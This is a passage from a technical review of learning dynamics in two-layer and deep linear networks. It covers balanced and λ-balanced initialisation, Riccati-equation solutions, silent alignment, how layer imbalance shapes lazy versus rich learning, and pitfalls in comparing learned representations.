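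For joint training, they made both the teachers and the students nonlinear. Each teacher had 100 inputs, 4 hidden units and 50 outputs, with leaky ReLU units in the hidden and output layers. They varied the alignment and strength of the auxiliary task for target task strengths of 0.84, 3 and 100. The results resembled those for linear networks. Stronger, aligned auxiliary tasks improved performance on weak tasks, poorly aligned ones reduced it on moderately strong tasks, and performance on very strong tasks hardly changed.

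Both comparisons are qualitative and use small artificial tasks. The first, like the earlier tanh simulation, uses a task that a linear network could learn. The joint-training test is more informative in this respect because its teachers are nonlinear.

### Random weights and random inputs

Later work has relaxed the two most artificial assumptions, aligned initial weights and orthonormal inputs. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) analyse networks of any depth with random initial weights of ordinary size, Gaussian inputs and noisy targets. They let the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. A finite Gaussian sample isn't exactly white even if its distribution is, so their theory includes the sampling errors in Σxx that Lampinen and Ganguli remove by whitening the inputs.

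Dynamical mean field theory replaces the many entries of each layer's vectors with one representative random process. Its equations track how strongly that process correlates with itself at different times and how it responds to small disturbances. Solving them gives the training and test error at every step. Apart from the irreducible noise in the targets, the test error is the sum of a bias, a variance due to limited width and a variance due to limited data. Averaging many networks with different initial weights and training sets would remove the two variances, but limited width and data would still slow the decline of the bias.

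The theory also explains why the effect of width on training depends on the scaling. If the scaling keeps the rate of feature learning constant as the network widens, wider networks converge faster and the best learning rate stays roughly the same. Under the scaling that leads to lazy learning at infinite width, wider networks can train more slowly, and the best learning rate increases with width. The theory gives a closed set of equations to be solved numerically rather than a formula like the S-shaped curve, and the main analysis covers a single output, where the teacher has only one mode.

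*Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) describes the hidden weights in this setting as spiked random matrices, which consist of a random bulk plus a few strong directions. The trained weights thus have the same kind of structure as noisy data generated by a teacher. Watanabe and colleagues also analyse the final generalisation error in their model of inputs with one dominant direction.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, derive the detection wave without assuming an aligned start. They assume whitened inputs and a network with one layer initialised at zero and the other at a small random matrix with perpendicular columns. In the tasks they treat, the number of modes grows with the size of the network, so the wave moves through a continuous range of strengths. At time t = k·ln(1/ρ), where ρ sets the size of the initial weights and τ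 = 1, the network has learned the modes of Σyx stronger than 1/(2k), as far as its width allows. This result concerns only the fit to the training data. Martin and colleagues point out that learning the strongest directions first improves generalisation only if those directions come from real structure rather than sampling noise.

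## Starting weights that are not aligned with the task

The derivation of the S-shaped learning curve assumes that the starting weights already have the task's singular vectors, and arranging this requires solving the task first. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022) solve the two-layer network under the weaker condition that the layers match each other, though they need not match the task. Their formula holds for both large and small weights and describes how misaligned weights turn towards the task's modes. It doesn't cover ordinary random weights, which need separate arguments. In this section, Σxx and Σyx are averages over the examples.

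### One equation for both layers

In 1998, Kenji Fukumizu found that balanced weights turn the two flow equations into a single equation with a known solution. Stack W1ᵀ on top of W2 to form a tall matrix Q, with a row for every input and output unit and a column for every hidden unit. The product QQᵀ then has four blocks:

| W1ᵀW1 | (W2W1)ᵀ |
|---|---|
| W2W1 | W2W2ᵀ |

These are the products that determine the outputs, the hidden similarities and the neural tangent kernel, so one formula for QQᵀ describes all three.

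Let F be the symmetric matrix of the same size with Σyx in the lower left block, its transpose in the upper right, and zeros elsewhere. With whitened inputs, the flow equations are

τ dW1ᵀ/dt = ΣyxᵀW2 − W1ᵀ(W2ᵀW2)

τ dW2/dt = ΣyxW1ᵀ − W2(W1W1ᵀ).

The terms with Σyx stack up to FQ. Balance makes W2ᵀW2 equal to W1W1ᵀ, and QᵀQ is the sum of the two, so each equals ½QᵀQ. Therefore

τ dQ/dt = FQ − ½QQᵀQ,

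and the product rule gives

τ d(QQᵀ)/dt = F(QQᵀ) + (QQᵀ)F − (QQᵀ)².

This is a matrix Riccati equation. Like the logistic equation for one mode, it has a linear part that drives growth and a quadratic part that limits it. If Q0 holds the starting weights, the solution is

QQᵀ(t) = E Q0 (I + Q0ᵀTQ0)⁻¹ Q0ᵀE,

where E = exp(Ft/τ) and T = ½F⁻¹(E² − I). Differentiation confirms it: the outer factors E produce the two terms with F, and since T changes at the rate E²/τ, the inverse produces the quadratic term. Without that quadratic term the weights would simply grow as EQ0. For a single mode that starts at strength u0 in both layers, the formula reduces to the S-shaped curve.

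This version is hard to compute numerically because E contains exponentials that grow without limit. Braun and colleagues rewrote it so that only decaying exponentials remain, and extended it to networks with different numbers of inputs and outputs. They compared the formula with gradient descent on 50 networks of random size, each with random data. The gap between the predicted and simulated loss shrank as they lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.0005, as expected for a solution of gradient flow.

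### Where balanced weights end up

F has two eigenvectors for each mode. Stacking the mode's input direction v on its output direction u gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, and stacking v on −u gives one with eigenvalue −s. Early in training, weights that connect v to u with the right sign therefore grow, while those that connect them with the wrong sign shrink.

At late times, only the growing part matters. Write Y0 for the starting weights measured along the growing eigenvectors, with one row per mode. The factor EQ0 then grows like exp(St/τ)Y0, while the bracket grows like ½Y0ᵀS⁻¹exp(2St/τ)Y0. If the rows of Y0 are linearly independent, the exponentials cancel and so does Y0. The result is

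W2W1 → USVᵀ, W1ᵀW1 → VSVᵀ, W2W2ᵀ → USUᵀ.

The network reaches the global minimum, and its hidden representation depends only on the task. The final weight products are the same as those reached from small, aligned starting weights. Braun and colleagues prove this limit for every start that meets their assumptions, regardless of the size of the initial weights or the function they compute.

### What the assumptions exclude

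The whitening assumption excludes correlated inputs. The full-rank assumption requires both Σyx and the starting function W2W1 to have as many modes as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. This rules out a hidden layer too narrow for the task, a task with missing modes, and a network that starts at exactly zero in some direction.

If U0S0V0ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the starting function, every balanced pair of layers has the form W1 = R√S0V0ᵀ and W2 = U0√S0Rᵀ, where the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors. The directions and sizes are arbitrary, but both layers must share the same hidden directions and sizes. Two layers of independent random weights don't meet this condition. If the weights are small, W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ is tiny compared with the final weights, but at the start it is about as large as W2ᵀW2 and W1W1ᵀ themselves. The balanced formula is therefore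 least reliable while random weights are aligning.

The last assumption concerns the matrix

B = U0ᵀU + V0ᵀV,

which compares the starting directions with those of the task and must be non-singular. For balanced weights, Y0 equals Bᵀ√S0Rᵀ/√2. A singular B therefore means that some combination of modes has no growing part. The simplest case is the one-unit network with a positive target and w1 = −w2, which ends at the saddle at zero.

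In larger networks with as many inputs as outputs, the condition still excludes half of balanced starts with random directions. Balanced weights keep their rank during training, so the determinant of W2W1 can't pass through zero and change sign. If its sign differs from that of the determinant of Σyx, gradient flow can't reach Σyx and ends at a saddle. This almost never happens when the numbers of inputs and outputs differ, or when the two layers start from independent random weights in a sufficiently wide network. Small numerical errors can also push a simulated network off the saddle. A later section covers the most important case, the reversal of a task the network has already learned.

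### Large balanced weights

The limit above shows that large starting weights still lead to a representation shaped by the task if they are balanced. This is an exception to the usual pattern, since researchers usually associate large starting weights with fast, lazy learning and small ones with slow, rich learning.

Suppose both modes in the two-item task from the first section, which has target strengths of 4.24 and 1.41, start at a strength of 10. Then W1ᵀW1 is 10 times the identity, and the representations of A and B are perpendicular. The formula for the S-shaped curve also holds for starting strengths above s, where it gives strengths that fall towards their targets without a plateau. They come within 1% of their targets at 0.48τ and 1.58τ, compared with 1.53τ and 4.19τ from a starting strength of 0.001. Both networks end with a cosine of 0.5 between the representations of the two items.

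Braun and colleagues demonstrate the same separation by training networks on a hierarchy of eight living things from three kinds of starting weights. The network with small random weights learned in steps and ended with the similarity structure of the task. The one with large random weights learned fast, along an exponential curve, but ended with a different structure. The one with large balanced weights also learned along an exponential curve, but its final similarities matched those of the network that started with small weights. All three networks computed the same function at the end.

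Unlike an aligned start, large balanced weights require no knowledge of the task. They do require coordination between the layers, which standard initialisation schemes don't provide. The gain in speed also depends on whether one measures time along the gradient flow or counts gradient descent steps. In the two-item example, the curvature of the error surface is about 3.4 times as large at the large start as at the solution. Gradient descent therefore needs correspondingly smaller steps to follow the flow, which cancels the saving in iterations unless the learning rate rises later. The example is more useful as evidence about representations. The mismatch between the layers preserves the old hidden representation during fast learning, and the next section varies that mismatch.

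### How misaligned modes separate

To track how the weights align, Braun and colleagues consider a simpler family of starting weights, W1 = PVᵀ and W2 = UPᵀ, where P is any invertible matrix. The network then computes UHVᵀ with H = PᵀP. Each diagonal entry of H is the current strength of a mode, and each off-diagonal entry measures how strongly the input direction of one mode drives the output direction of another. The off-diagonal entries must reach zero before the network can solve the task, and they are already zero if the starting weights are aligned.

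The flow equations for this start combine into

τ dH/dt = SH + HS − 2H².

This equation becomes linear when written for the inverse of H:

τ d(H⁻¹)/dt = 2I − SH⁻¹ − H⁻¹S.

Solving it entry by entry and inverting again gives

H(t) = [exp(−St/τ)·H0⁻¹·exp(−St/τ) + (I − exp(−2St/τ))·S⁻¹]⁻¹.

If two modes of strength 1 start with diagonal entries of 0.01 and a coupling of 0.005, the coupling grows before it decays. It peaks at about 0.135 near 2.37τ, when each diagonal entry has reached 0.5, and vanishes as the diagonal entries approach 1. At the peak, the network sends 27 times as much of each input pattern to the wrong output as it did at the start.

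The eigenvectors of H0 explain the rise. The starting weights contain the sum of the two modes with strength 0.015 and their difference with strength 0.005. Both patterns follow S-shaped curves towards 1, but the sum has a head start and is half learned at 2.09τ, compared with 2.65τ for the difference. The coupling equals half the gap between the two curves, so it peaks between these times. For modes of equal strength s whose starting entries are small, Braun and colleagues place the peak at

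t = (τ/4s)·ln[ s(s − a1 − a2) / (a1a2 − b²) ],

where a1 and a2 are the starting diagonal entries and b is the coupling. If a1 + a2 is greater than s, the coupling has no peak and only declines. They also give a shortened formula for the diagonal entries at small starting weights, but it omits second-order terms and works only early in training. In this example it levels off at 0.5 instead of 1.

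The exact solution shows that small starting weights keep the coupling near zero throughout training only for modes of different strengths, although Braun and colleagues write that it stays near zero from small random weights. The table gives the peak coupling for the same starting pattern at three sizes. In each case, the coupling starts half as large as the diagonal entries.

| Starting diagonal entries | Strengths 1 and 1 | Strengths 2 and 1 |
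|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.135 at 2.37τ | 0.129 at 1.52τ |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 at 4.68τ | 0.047 at 2.74τ |
| 0.000001 | 0.134 at 6.98τ | 0.015 at 3.90τ |

With equal strengths, a smaller start delays both patterns by the same amount, so the gap between their curves stays the same. With strengths s1 > s2, while the network's output is small, the stronger mode grows at the rate 2s1/τ and the coupling grows at the rate (s1 + s2)/τ. The coupling therefore shrinks relative to the stronger mode by a factor of exp(−(s1 − s2)t/τ). With a smaller start, this relative shrinking lasts longer before the network learns the stronger mode. If ε is the size of the starting entries, the peak coupling is proportional to ε^((s1 − s2)/(2s1)), which is the fourth root of ε for strengths 2 and 1.

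The coupling that remains between modes of equal strength is harmless, because the singular value decomposition doesn't determine their directions uniquely. Any rotation of the pair within its plane is equally valid. In the example, the sum and the difference are also valid modes, and the network is aligned with them from the start. Modes of nearly equal strength are harder because their directions are well defined, and the network needs extremely small starting weights to align with them before it begins to fit the data.

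These results justify using the aligned formula to describe learning from small starting weights, as long as the strengths are well separated. They don't yet apply to independent random layers, which are not balanced.

### Small random weights and silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, study networks whose starting weights are independent Gaussians of small size σ. They find that the kernel aligns with the task while the loss is still almost unchanged, and they call this silent alignment.

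In their simplest case, the network has whitened inputs and one output, and the target is s times the input's component along a unit vector β. Let h = W1β be the hidden activity that this direction causes, and let w be the vector of weights from the hidden units to the output. While the weights are small, the network's own output hardly affects the gradient, and so

τ dh/dt = s·w, τ dw/dt = s·h.

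The sum h + w grows exponentially and the difference h − w shrinks exponentially, so after a time of order τ/s the two layers are aligned with nearly the same hidden direction. The rest of W1 has barely changed, so W1 approaches a single mode that responds only to β. This calculation doesn't require the weights to be balanced. It describes the same growth along the eigenvectors of F, while the weights are still too small for the quadratic term to matter.

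The loss doesn't fall noticeably until a time of order (τ/s)·ln(s/σ²). Smaller weights postpone this second phase but leave the duration of the first unchanged, so the phases separate as σ shrinks. By the time the network starts to fit the data, its kernel has approached the form

c(t)·xᵀ(I + ββᵀ)x′,

and from then on only the factor c(t) grows. The growth of this factor speeds up learning without changing its direction. A model with the kernel held fixed would pass through the same functions, only on a different clock. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that the trained network computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel, up to an error that vanishes with σ. Kernel regression is what a model with fixed features performs. The network therefore learns its features first and afterwards behaves as if they had always been there.

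For a linear network with one output, this conclusion has limited consequences for prediction. Atanasov and colleagues also show that regression with the kernel from any point during training would give the same final function. The learned kernel does differ from the early one in how easily the network could learn a related task, which they examine separately.

The result is more informative for nonlinear networks, where different kernels generally lead to different functions. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels at around t = 50, while the loss and the size of the kernel began to change only at around t = 300. Regression with the final kernel predicted the network's outputs on new images well, unlike regression with the initial kernel. They found similar behaviour with whitened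 colour photographs from two classes, and in a small residual network trained on 100 such images with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. These tests are more informative about nonlinear learning than the earlier tanh simulation, although two-class problems are simple.

The effect is more limited in networks with more than two weight matrices. As σ shrinks, their alignment time grows in the same way as the time at which the loss falls, so smaller starting weights no longer guarantee a wider separation between the two. The evidence that the phases remain distinct in these networks comes from simulations. Correlated inputs also weaken the effect, because the kernel's eigenvectors have to keep changing while the loss falls. Regression with the final kernel then no longer reproduces the network.

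The late turn in the simulations of Watanabe and colleagues fits this account. The equations for early learning contain only Σyx, so small weights align with it whether or not the inputs are white. With correlated inputs, any correction therefore happens while the loss is falling.

### How quickly many modes align

A network with a single output has only one mode to align with. Martin and colleagues work out how long alignment takes when there are many modes, using the Riccati formula with an extra term for unequal layers.

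In this scheme, W2 begins at zero, so the first change in W2W1 is proportional to ΣyxW1ᵀW1. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, W1ᵀW1 is a multiple of the identity, and the network moves along the task's modes from the start. A narrower hidden layer initially receives only a random part of the input space, so the network starts out misaligned and has to rotate toward the task's modes.

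As ρ, which sets the size of the starting weights, goes to zero, the turning takes a fixed amount of time while the loss stays at its initial value. Martin and colleagues compare the space spanned by the network's k strongest modes with the space spanned by the task's. They prove that the squared distance between the two shrinks at least as fast as

exp(−2(sk − sk+1)t/τ).

The gap between neighbouring strengths sets the rate, as it did for two coupled modes. If two strengths are equal, the network may still find the plane that the pair spans, but no particular directions within it.

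The modes' alignment when the network learns them depends on both the gap between their strengths and the starting size. The network learns mode k at about (τ/2sk)·ln(1/ρ). At that time, the bound is ρ raised to the power (sk − sk+1)/sk. For strengths of 2 and 1 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.001, so alignment is nearly complete. If the strengths differ by only 10% and ρ is the same, the bound is about 0.25, and the two modes are still substantially mixed when learning begins.

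In large noisy data sets, the gaps between neighbouring strengths nearly vanish. Martin and colleagues show that the bound then weakens from an exponential to 1/t, unless a lasting gap separates the leading modes from the rest. The whole space that the network uses aligns exponentially fast if the network has more hidden units than the task has modes. With fewer hidden units, the cutoff falls among closely spaced strengths, and the remaining error decays only as 1/t. Their simulations, with 500 inputs and outputs, closely match these predictions.

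In the limit where the starting size ρ goes to zero, alignment is complete before any mode grows, and the loss then depends only on which modes have not yet been learned. One figure illustrating this limit uses ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far below any starting size used in practice. For realistic small weights, it is therefore safer to expect alignment with groups of similar modes than with each mode separately.

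### Ordinary random weights after one step

A network's features can turn towards the task without small starting weights. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) start from ordinary Gaussian weights and take a single step of gradient descent. Their network has one output and any number of layers. They scale the output so that it starts near zero and so that the features still change when the layers become infinitely wide.

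Let K be the matrix of inner products between the n training inputs, divided by the input dimension D, and let y be the vector of targets. At the start, the hidden similarities in every layer equal K. After one step with learning rate η, those in hidden layer ℓ are

K + (η²·dℓ/n²)·K y yᵀK, with dℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The added term has rank one. It measures how far each input extends along the input-output correlation, so the direction that emerges in silent alignment is already present after the first step. The term grows steeply with depth and is 385 times as strong in the tenth hidden layer as in the first. In simulations of a network with ten hidden layers, the measured change approached the value given by this formula as width increased.

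To find out whether the changed features predict better, Bhandarkar and Hanin freeze them and fit new output weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The resulting predictor equals the one fitted on the unchanged features, multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The penalty shrinks predictions, and the learned direction partly reverses this shrinkage. Without a penalty the constant is 1, so the step doesn't change the predictor. This agrees with the finding by Atanasov and colleagues that the kernel's evolution doesn't alter the final function of a linear network.

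Enlarging the predictions restores some of the signal but also amplifies noise. The net effect can be an improvement when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in the others and the target depends on that direction. Suppose there are five times as many input dimensions as examples, and the variance along this direction is 11 times that along any other. By their formula, the learned features can then beat every ridge predictor on the original features if the target's squared alignment with this direction, divided by the noise variance, is between about 0.13 and 0.48. Being in this range is sufficient but not necessary for an advantage. The step must also be large enough, or the layer deep enough, for η²ℓ³ to be comparable to the input dimension.

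If the inputs are whitened, so that they vary equally in all directions, a linear predictor using the changed features is never more accurate than an optimally tuned ridge predictor using the original features. Alignment is easiest to derive for whitened inputs, but by this test it doesn't improve accuracy for them. The test covers only one training step and a linear predictor, so it doesn't rule out benefits from longer training or in nonlinear networks. It does mean that a kernel's alignment with the training targets is not, by itself, evidence that the network will generalise better.

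## Layers of unequal size and the choice of hidden representation

Balanced weights that reach the global minimum always produce the same hidden similarities. Without balance, the relative size of the two layers at the start of training helps determine which representation the network learns. Below, Σxx and Σyx are sums over the examples.

### What the outputs leave undetermined

Replacing W1 by GW1 and W2 by W2G⁻¹, for an invertible G that is not just a rotation or a reflection, generally changes the hidden similarities but never the output. In the two-item task from the first section, this freedom is almost complete. Any two vectors that don't lie on one line can represent A and B, because some W2 will always map them to the targets (3, 1) and (3, −1). If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is c, the squared entries of W2 add up to

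18/(1 + c) + 2/(1 − c).

A cosine of 0.5, which balanced training produces, gives 16, the smallest possible value. A cosine of 0 gives 20, and a cosine of −0.9, which makes the two items nearly opposite, gives 181. All of these networks have zero training error, but they require weights of different sizes, which matters once the weights are noisy.

### λ-balanced weights

Gradient flow preserves W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, so the initial weights restrict which of these solutions it can reach. Dominé and colleagues solve the dynamics for λ-balanced weights, where this difference equals λI and λ is positive if the second layer is larger and negative if the first is. They also assume whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Any nonzero λ limits the hidden width. A positive λ requires W2ᵀW2 to have full rank, which is impossible with more hidden units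 than outputs, and a negative λ likewise rules out more hidden units than inputs.

The derivation follows the balanced case from the previous section, but W1W1ᵀ now equals ½QᵀQ − ½λI and W2ᵀW2 equals ½QᵀQ + ½λI. Substituting these into the flow equations gives the same Riccati equation for QQᵀ, except that the two diagonal blocks of F, which were zero in the balanced case, are now −½λI and ½λI. The earlier solution formula still holds with the new F. Dominé and colleagues simulated networks at λ = −2, 0 and 2, and the loss, outputs, weight correlations and kernel matched the formula's predictions.

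In wide networks with LeCun initialisation, each entry of the difference comes close to the value this condition requires, and Dominé and colleagues calculate that λ is then the number of outputs divided by the number of hidden units, minus 1. But small deviations in many entries can add up to a large deviation in the whole matrix. If all three layers are equally wide, the expected λ is 0, yet the eigenvalues of the difference have a standard deviation of about 1.4 at any large width. The whole matrix comes close to a multiple of the identity only if the inputs and outputs greatly outnumber the hidden units. The exact formulas therefore fit a deliberately constructed initialisation better than an ordinary random one, even in a very wide network.

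### From S-shaped to exponential curves

For each mode of strength s, the new F has eigenvalues ±√(s² + λ²/4), which set the speed of learning. At λ = 0 the positive eigenvalue is s, so stronger modes learn faster. At λ = 10, modes of strength 2.646, 1.732 and 1 have positive eigenvalues of 5.66, 5.29 and 5.10, so they learn at nearly the same speed.

When the network starts aligned, each mode follows the equation for unequal layers from the discussion of two-layer networks, τ du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²)(s − u). Dominé and colleagues solve it for every λ. The solution is S-shaped at λ = 0 and approaches the exponential curve 1 − exp(−|λ|t/τ) when λ is large, whether positive or negative. The table shows when each mode reaches half its final strength, starting from 0.001.

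| Size of λ | s = 2.646 | s = 1.732 | s = 1 | Slowest time divided by fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49τ | 2.15τ | 3.45τ | 2.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.87τ | 1.21τ | 1.81τ | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.42τ | 0.50τ | 0.60τ | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.068τ | 0.069τ | 0.069τ | 1.01 |

Even a λ of 0.1 halves the learning times, because one layer is no longer tiny and the mode has almost no plateau. Learning is also faster when measured in steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 divided by the largest curvature at the solution, half-learning the weakest mode takes about 180 steps at λ = 0 and 8 at λ = 10.

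The equation depends on λ only through λ², so two networks with λ = 10 and λ = −10 have identical learning curves if they start from the same aligned strengths, and it is impossible to tell from their outputs which layer is larger. An exponential curve does not prove that the layers are unequal either, because large balanced weights also produce one.

### The final hidden representation

The sign of λ does matter in the hidden layer. Let M = W1ᵀW1. Because W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ + λI,

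(W2W1)ᵀ(W2W1) = W1ᵀ(W1W1ᵀ + λI)W1 = M² + λM.

This holds throughout training. Once the network has learned the task, the left-hand side is VS²Vᵀ. With equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, completing the square gives

W1ᵀW1 = V(√(S² + λ²/4) − λ/2)Vᵀ.

The positive root is correct for both signs of λ, because a negative λ forces every eigenvalue of W1W1ᵀ to be at least |λ|. By the same argument, W2W2ᵀ has strengths √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2 along the output directions.

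The argument for W1ᵀW1 also applies to the task with four living things and seven features, if the network has four hidden units. The task's modes have strengths √7, √3, 1 and 1. The table shows how the three distinct strengths appear in the hidden layer, along with two of the resulting cosines.

| λ | Strengths in W1ᵀW1 | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.66, 10.29, 10.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
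| 0 | 2.65, 1.73, 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.66, 0.29, 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

When the first layer is much larger, λ is large and negative and every strength approaches |λ|, so the hidden layer represents the four items as almost unrelated, just as the one-hot inputs do. When the second layer is much larger, λ is large and positive and √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2 is approximately s²/λ, so the hidden similarities become a scaled-down copy of the target similarities. The hidden activity is then weak but strongly organised, with cosines close to those between the target vectors, which are 0.67 and 0.33. Balanced weights give a representation between these two.

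The two extreme matrices in the table differ by exactly ten times the identity. The network with λ = −10 thus contains the same task structure as the one with λ = 10, plus a large component that represents every item as distinct.

Both networks are lazy by the standard of the neural tangent kernel. For example, when a network with four inputs and four outputs learns modes of these strengths from W1 = 0 with λ = 10, the kernel's eigenvalues all start at 10 and end between 10.2 and 11.3. Yet the hidden representation starts at zero and comes to reflect the structure of the task. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. The large layer acts much like a fixed rotation, while the small one takes on the structure of the task but contributes little to the kernel. In their simulations, large random weights in both layers also kept the kernel fixed, but neither layer took on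 this structure.

### Funnels and delayed rich learning

If the input and output layers differ in size, a large imbalance in the wrong direction produces lazy learning followed much later by rich learning. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact analysis of the simplest example, a network with several inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The network computes a·w·x, where w holds the input weights and a is the output weight. The paper tracks a quantity δ. If both layers have the same learning rate, δ is a² minus the squared length of w, so it corresponds to λ. If the rates differ, each squared term is multiplied by the other layer's rate, so lowering the output layer's learning rate has much the same effect as increasing its starting weight.

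An initialization with δ > 0 is called upstream, because the earlier layer then learns faster, and one with δ < 0 is called downstream. The conserved quantity confines the weights to a curved surface, which has two separate sheets in the upstream case, so a can never change sign. In the downstream case, the surface is a single connected sheet, and a can pass through zero.

Let the inputs be white, let the target be s times the input's component along some direction, and let φ be the cosine between w and that direction. In a strongly downstream network, a adjusts within a time of order τ/|λ| to give the best fit that the current w allows. After that, w has to turn, and it does so slowly:

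τ dφ/dt = (s²/|λ|)·φ(1 − φ²).

With s = 1 and w initially 60° from the target direction, the fast phase lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.375. The cosine of the angle between w and the target then takes about 25τ to reach 0.99 at λ = −10, and about 250τ at λ = −100. An upstream network with λ = 10 and small w is within 1% of the target after about 0.5τ, because small input weights can turn to any direction almost immediately.

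The same reasoning applies to wider networks. A funnel has more inputs than outputs and as many hidden units as outputs. If its first layer is the large one, W1 passes on only part of the input space, and this part rarely contains all the directions needed for the task. The second layer quickly fits the task as well as these features allow, and the first then rotates slowly. If the second layer is the large one, it carries an error signal for every output back to the hidden units, and W1 can learn the task with hardly any change to the kernel. In an inverted funnel, which has more outputs than inputs, the roles are reversed, and a large second layer causes the delay. Kunin and colleagues find lazy learning at either extreme of relative layer size when there are at least as many hidden units as both inputs and outputs. Dominé and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where the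 kernel of square networks moved most at λ = 0. In funnels, it moved little for large positive λ and a great deal for large negative λ.

When the data leave part of the function undetermined, the sign of λ can also influence how the network generalises. Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. A network fits this example perfectly if it maps (1, 0) to 1, whatever its response z to the input (0, 1). Kunin and colleagues prove that balanced and upstream networks starting from a near-zero function converge to the solution of smallest norm, z = 0. A strongly downstream network instead keeps its initial direction. If w starts 60° from (1, 0), z ends at about 1.73. No delayed phase corrects this, because the network already fits the data.

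### Why a larger output layer speeds up feature learning in ReLU networks

In linear networks, the kernel changes quickly only if the layers are close to balanced. Kunin and colleagues show that this rule fails for ReLU units. Each hidden unit k in a two-layer ReLU network has its own conserved quantity δk, and the direction of its input weights decides which inputs activate it. With unit learning rates and μ for the product of the lengths of the unit's input and output weights, the direction turns at a speed proportional to

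(√(δk² + 4μ²) + δk) / 2μ.

For μ = 0.01, this factor is 100 if δk = 1, 1 if δk = 0 and 0.01 if δk = −1, so an upstream unit with a small output turns ten thousand times as readily as a downstream one. In a linear network, upstream units also turn quickly but have little effect on the kernel, because the large output weights dominate it. In a ReLU network, turning a unit switches it on for some inputs and off for others, which changes the kernel even if the weights move only a short distance. Downstream units keep nearly the same direction, so the network fits the data by reweighting fixed features, if it has enough of them.

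Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction by training wide ReLU networks on data generated by a narrow ReLU network with 100 inputs, varying the overall size of the starting weights and the imbalance between layers. Networks with small upstream initializations had the fastest change in the kernel and the lowest test error. (One figure caption labels this regime lazy, but the accompanying text and plots show rich learning.) Networks with small downstream initializations had to move their weights far and changed their kernel only late in training.

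They then looked for the effect in more realistic settings by dividing the first layer's starting weights by a factor. In models without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's weights by the same factor to preserve the initial function. In image classifiers, this adjustment strengthened or weakened the tendency of the first layer's filters to become edge detectors. On an artificial task built from nested features, it changed how many examples the network needed. In a one-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic, smaller starting weights in the embedding, which holds less than 6% of the parameters, greatly shortened the delay between memorising the training data and generalising from it.

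These results suggest that layer imbalance is a practical way to control feature learning, but the theory behind them covers only two-layer networks with ReLU-like units trained by gradient flow. In deeper nonlinear networks, each layer's activation pattern affects all the layers above it, and training on random batches of examples breaks the conservation law. In the experiments with transformers and image classifiers, the effect has the expected sign, but the theory makes no numerical prediction that these experiments could test.

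### Families of solutions with the same training error

The solutions so far come from particular starting weights. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every two-layer linear network with the lowest possible training error, regardless of how the network reached its weights, provided that the hidden layer is wide enough not to restrict which linear functions the network can compute. They do not assume whitened inputs. Within this set, they distinguish three families, each of which also minimises a further quantity.

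| Family | Quantity it minimises | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | None | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Squared size of W2W1 | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Squared size of W1X plus that of W2 | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Squared size of W1 plus that of W2 | Yes |

Besides allowing an invertible G to be inserted, the first two families let the hidden layer carry information about the inputs that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer gives it zero weight or cancels its effect on the output. Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom by choosing weights for a hierarchical task so that the hidden activities of its items formed the outline of an elephant while the outputs remained correct.

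They call a representation task-specific if the training data completely determine its similarity matrix, as in the last two families, and task-agnostic otherwise. The two task-specific families are the same for whitened inputs but can differ otherwise. Suppose the inputs for A and B have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 instead of being perpendicular, and the targets stay the same. The solution with the smallest representation norm still gives the hidden representations a cosine of 0.5, because their similarity depends only on the targets. The solution with the smallest weight norm gives them a cosine of 0.71, because their similarity also depends on that of the inputs.

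With whitened inputs, a λ-balanced network that learns its task always reaches a least-squares solution, but its weights have the minimum norm only if λ = 0. The well-organised representation at λ = 10 is therefore task-agnostic by this definition, since a different λ would have produced a different representation. Task-agnostic representations depend on something besides the data, but they can still have structure.

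### Comparisons that can mislead

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare two systems by testing whether linear regression can predict one system's activity from the other's. This test can fail for linear networks. If W1 is invertible, the hidden activity W1x preserves all the information in the input x. A linear map can then predict the hidden activity W1′x of any other linear network exactly, because W1′x = (W1′W1⁻¹)(W1x), even if that network has learned an unrelated task.

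Braun and colleagues measured the effect by moving networks at random through three of the families without changing their functions. Networks with the same function predicted each other slightly better on average, but the type of solution mattered more. When the two functions differed, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum-weight-norm solutions the worst. Predictions were poorest, even for the same function, when a task-specific representation was used to predict a task-agnostic one, because the task-agnostic representation contains input directions that the task-specific one has discarded.

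Representational similarity analysis, which correlates two similarity matrices, avoids some of these problems, but only for task-specific solutions. Correlations between networks from the same task-specific family stayed constant during the random walk. If either network was a least-squares solution, the correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation between a minimum-weight-norm solution and a minimum-representation-norm solution was imperfect even when both computed the same function.

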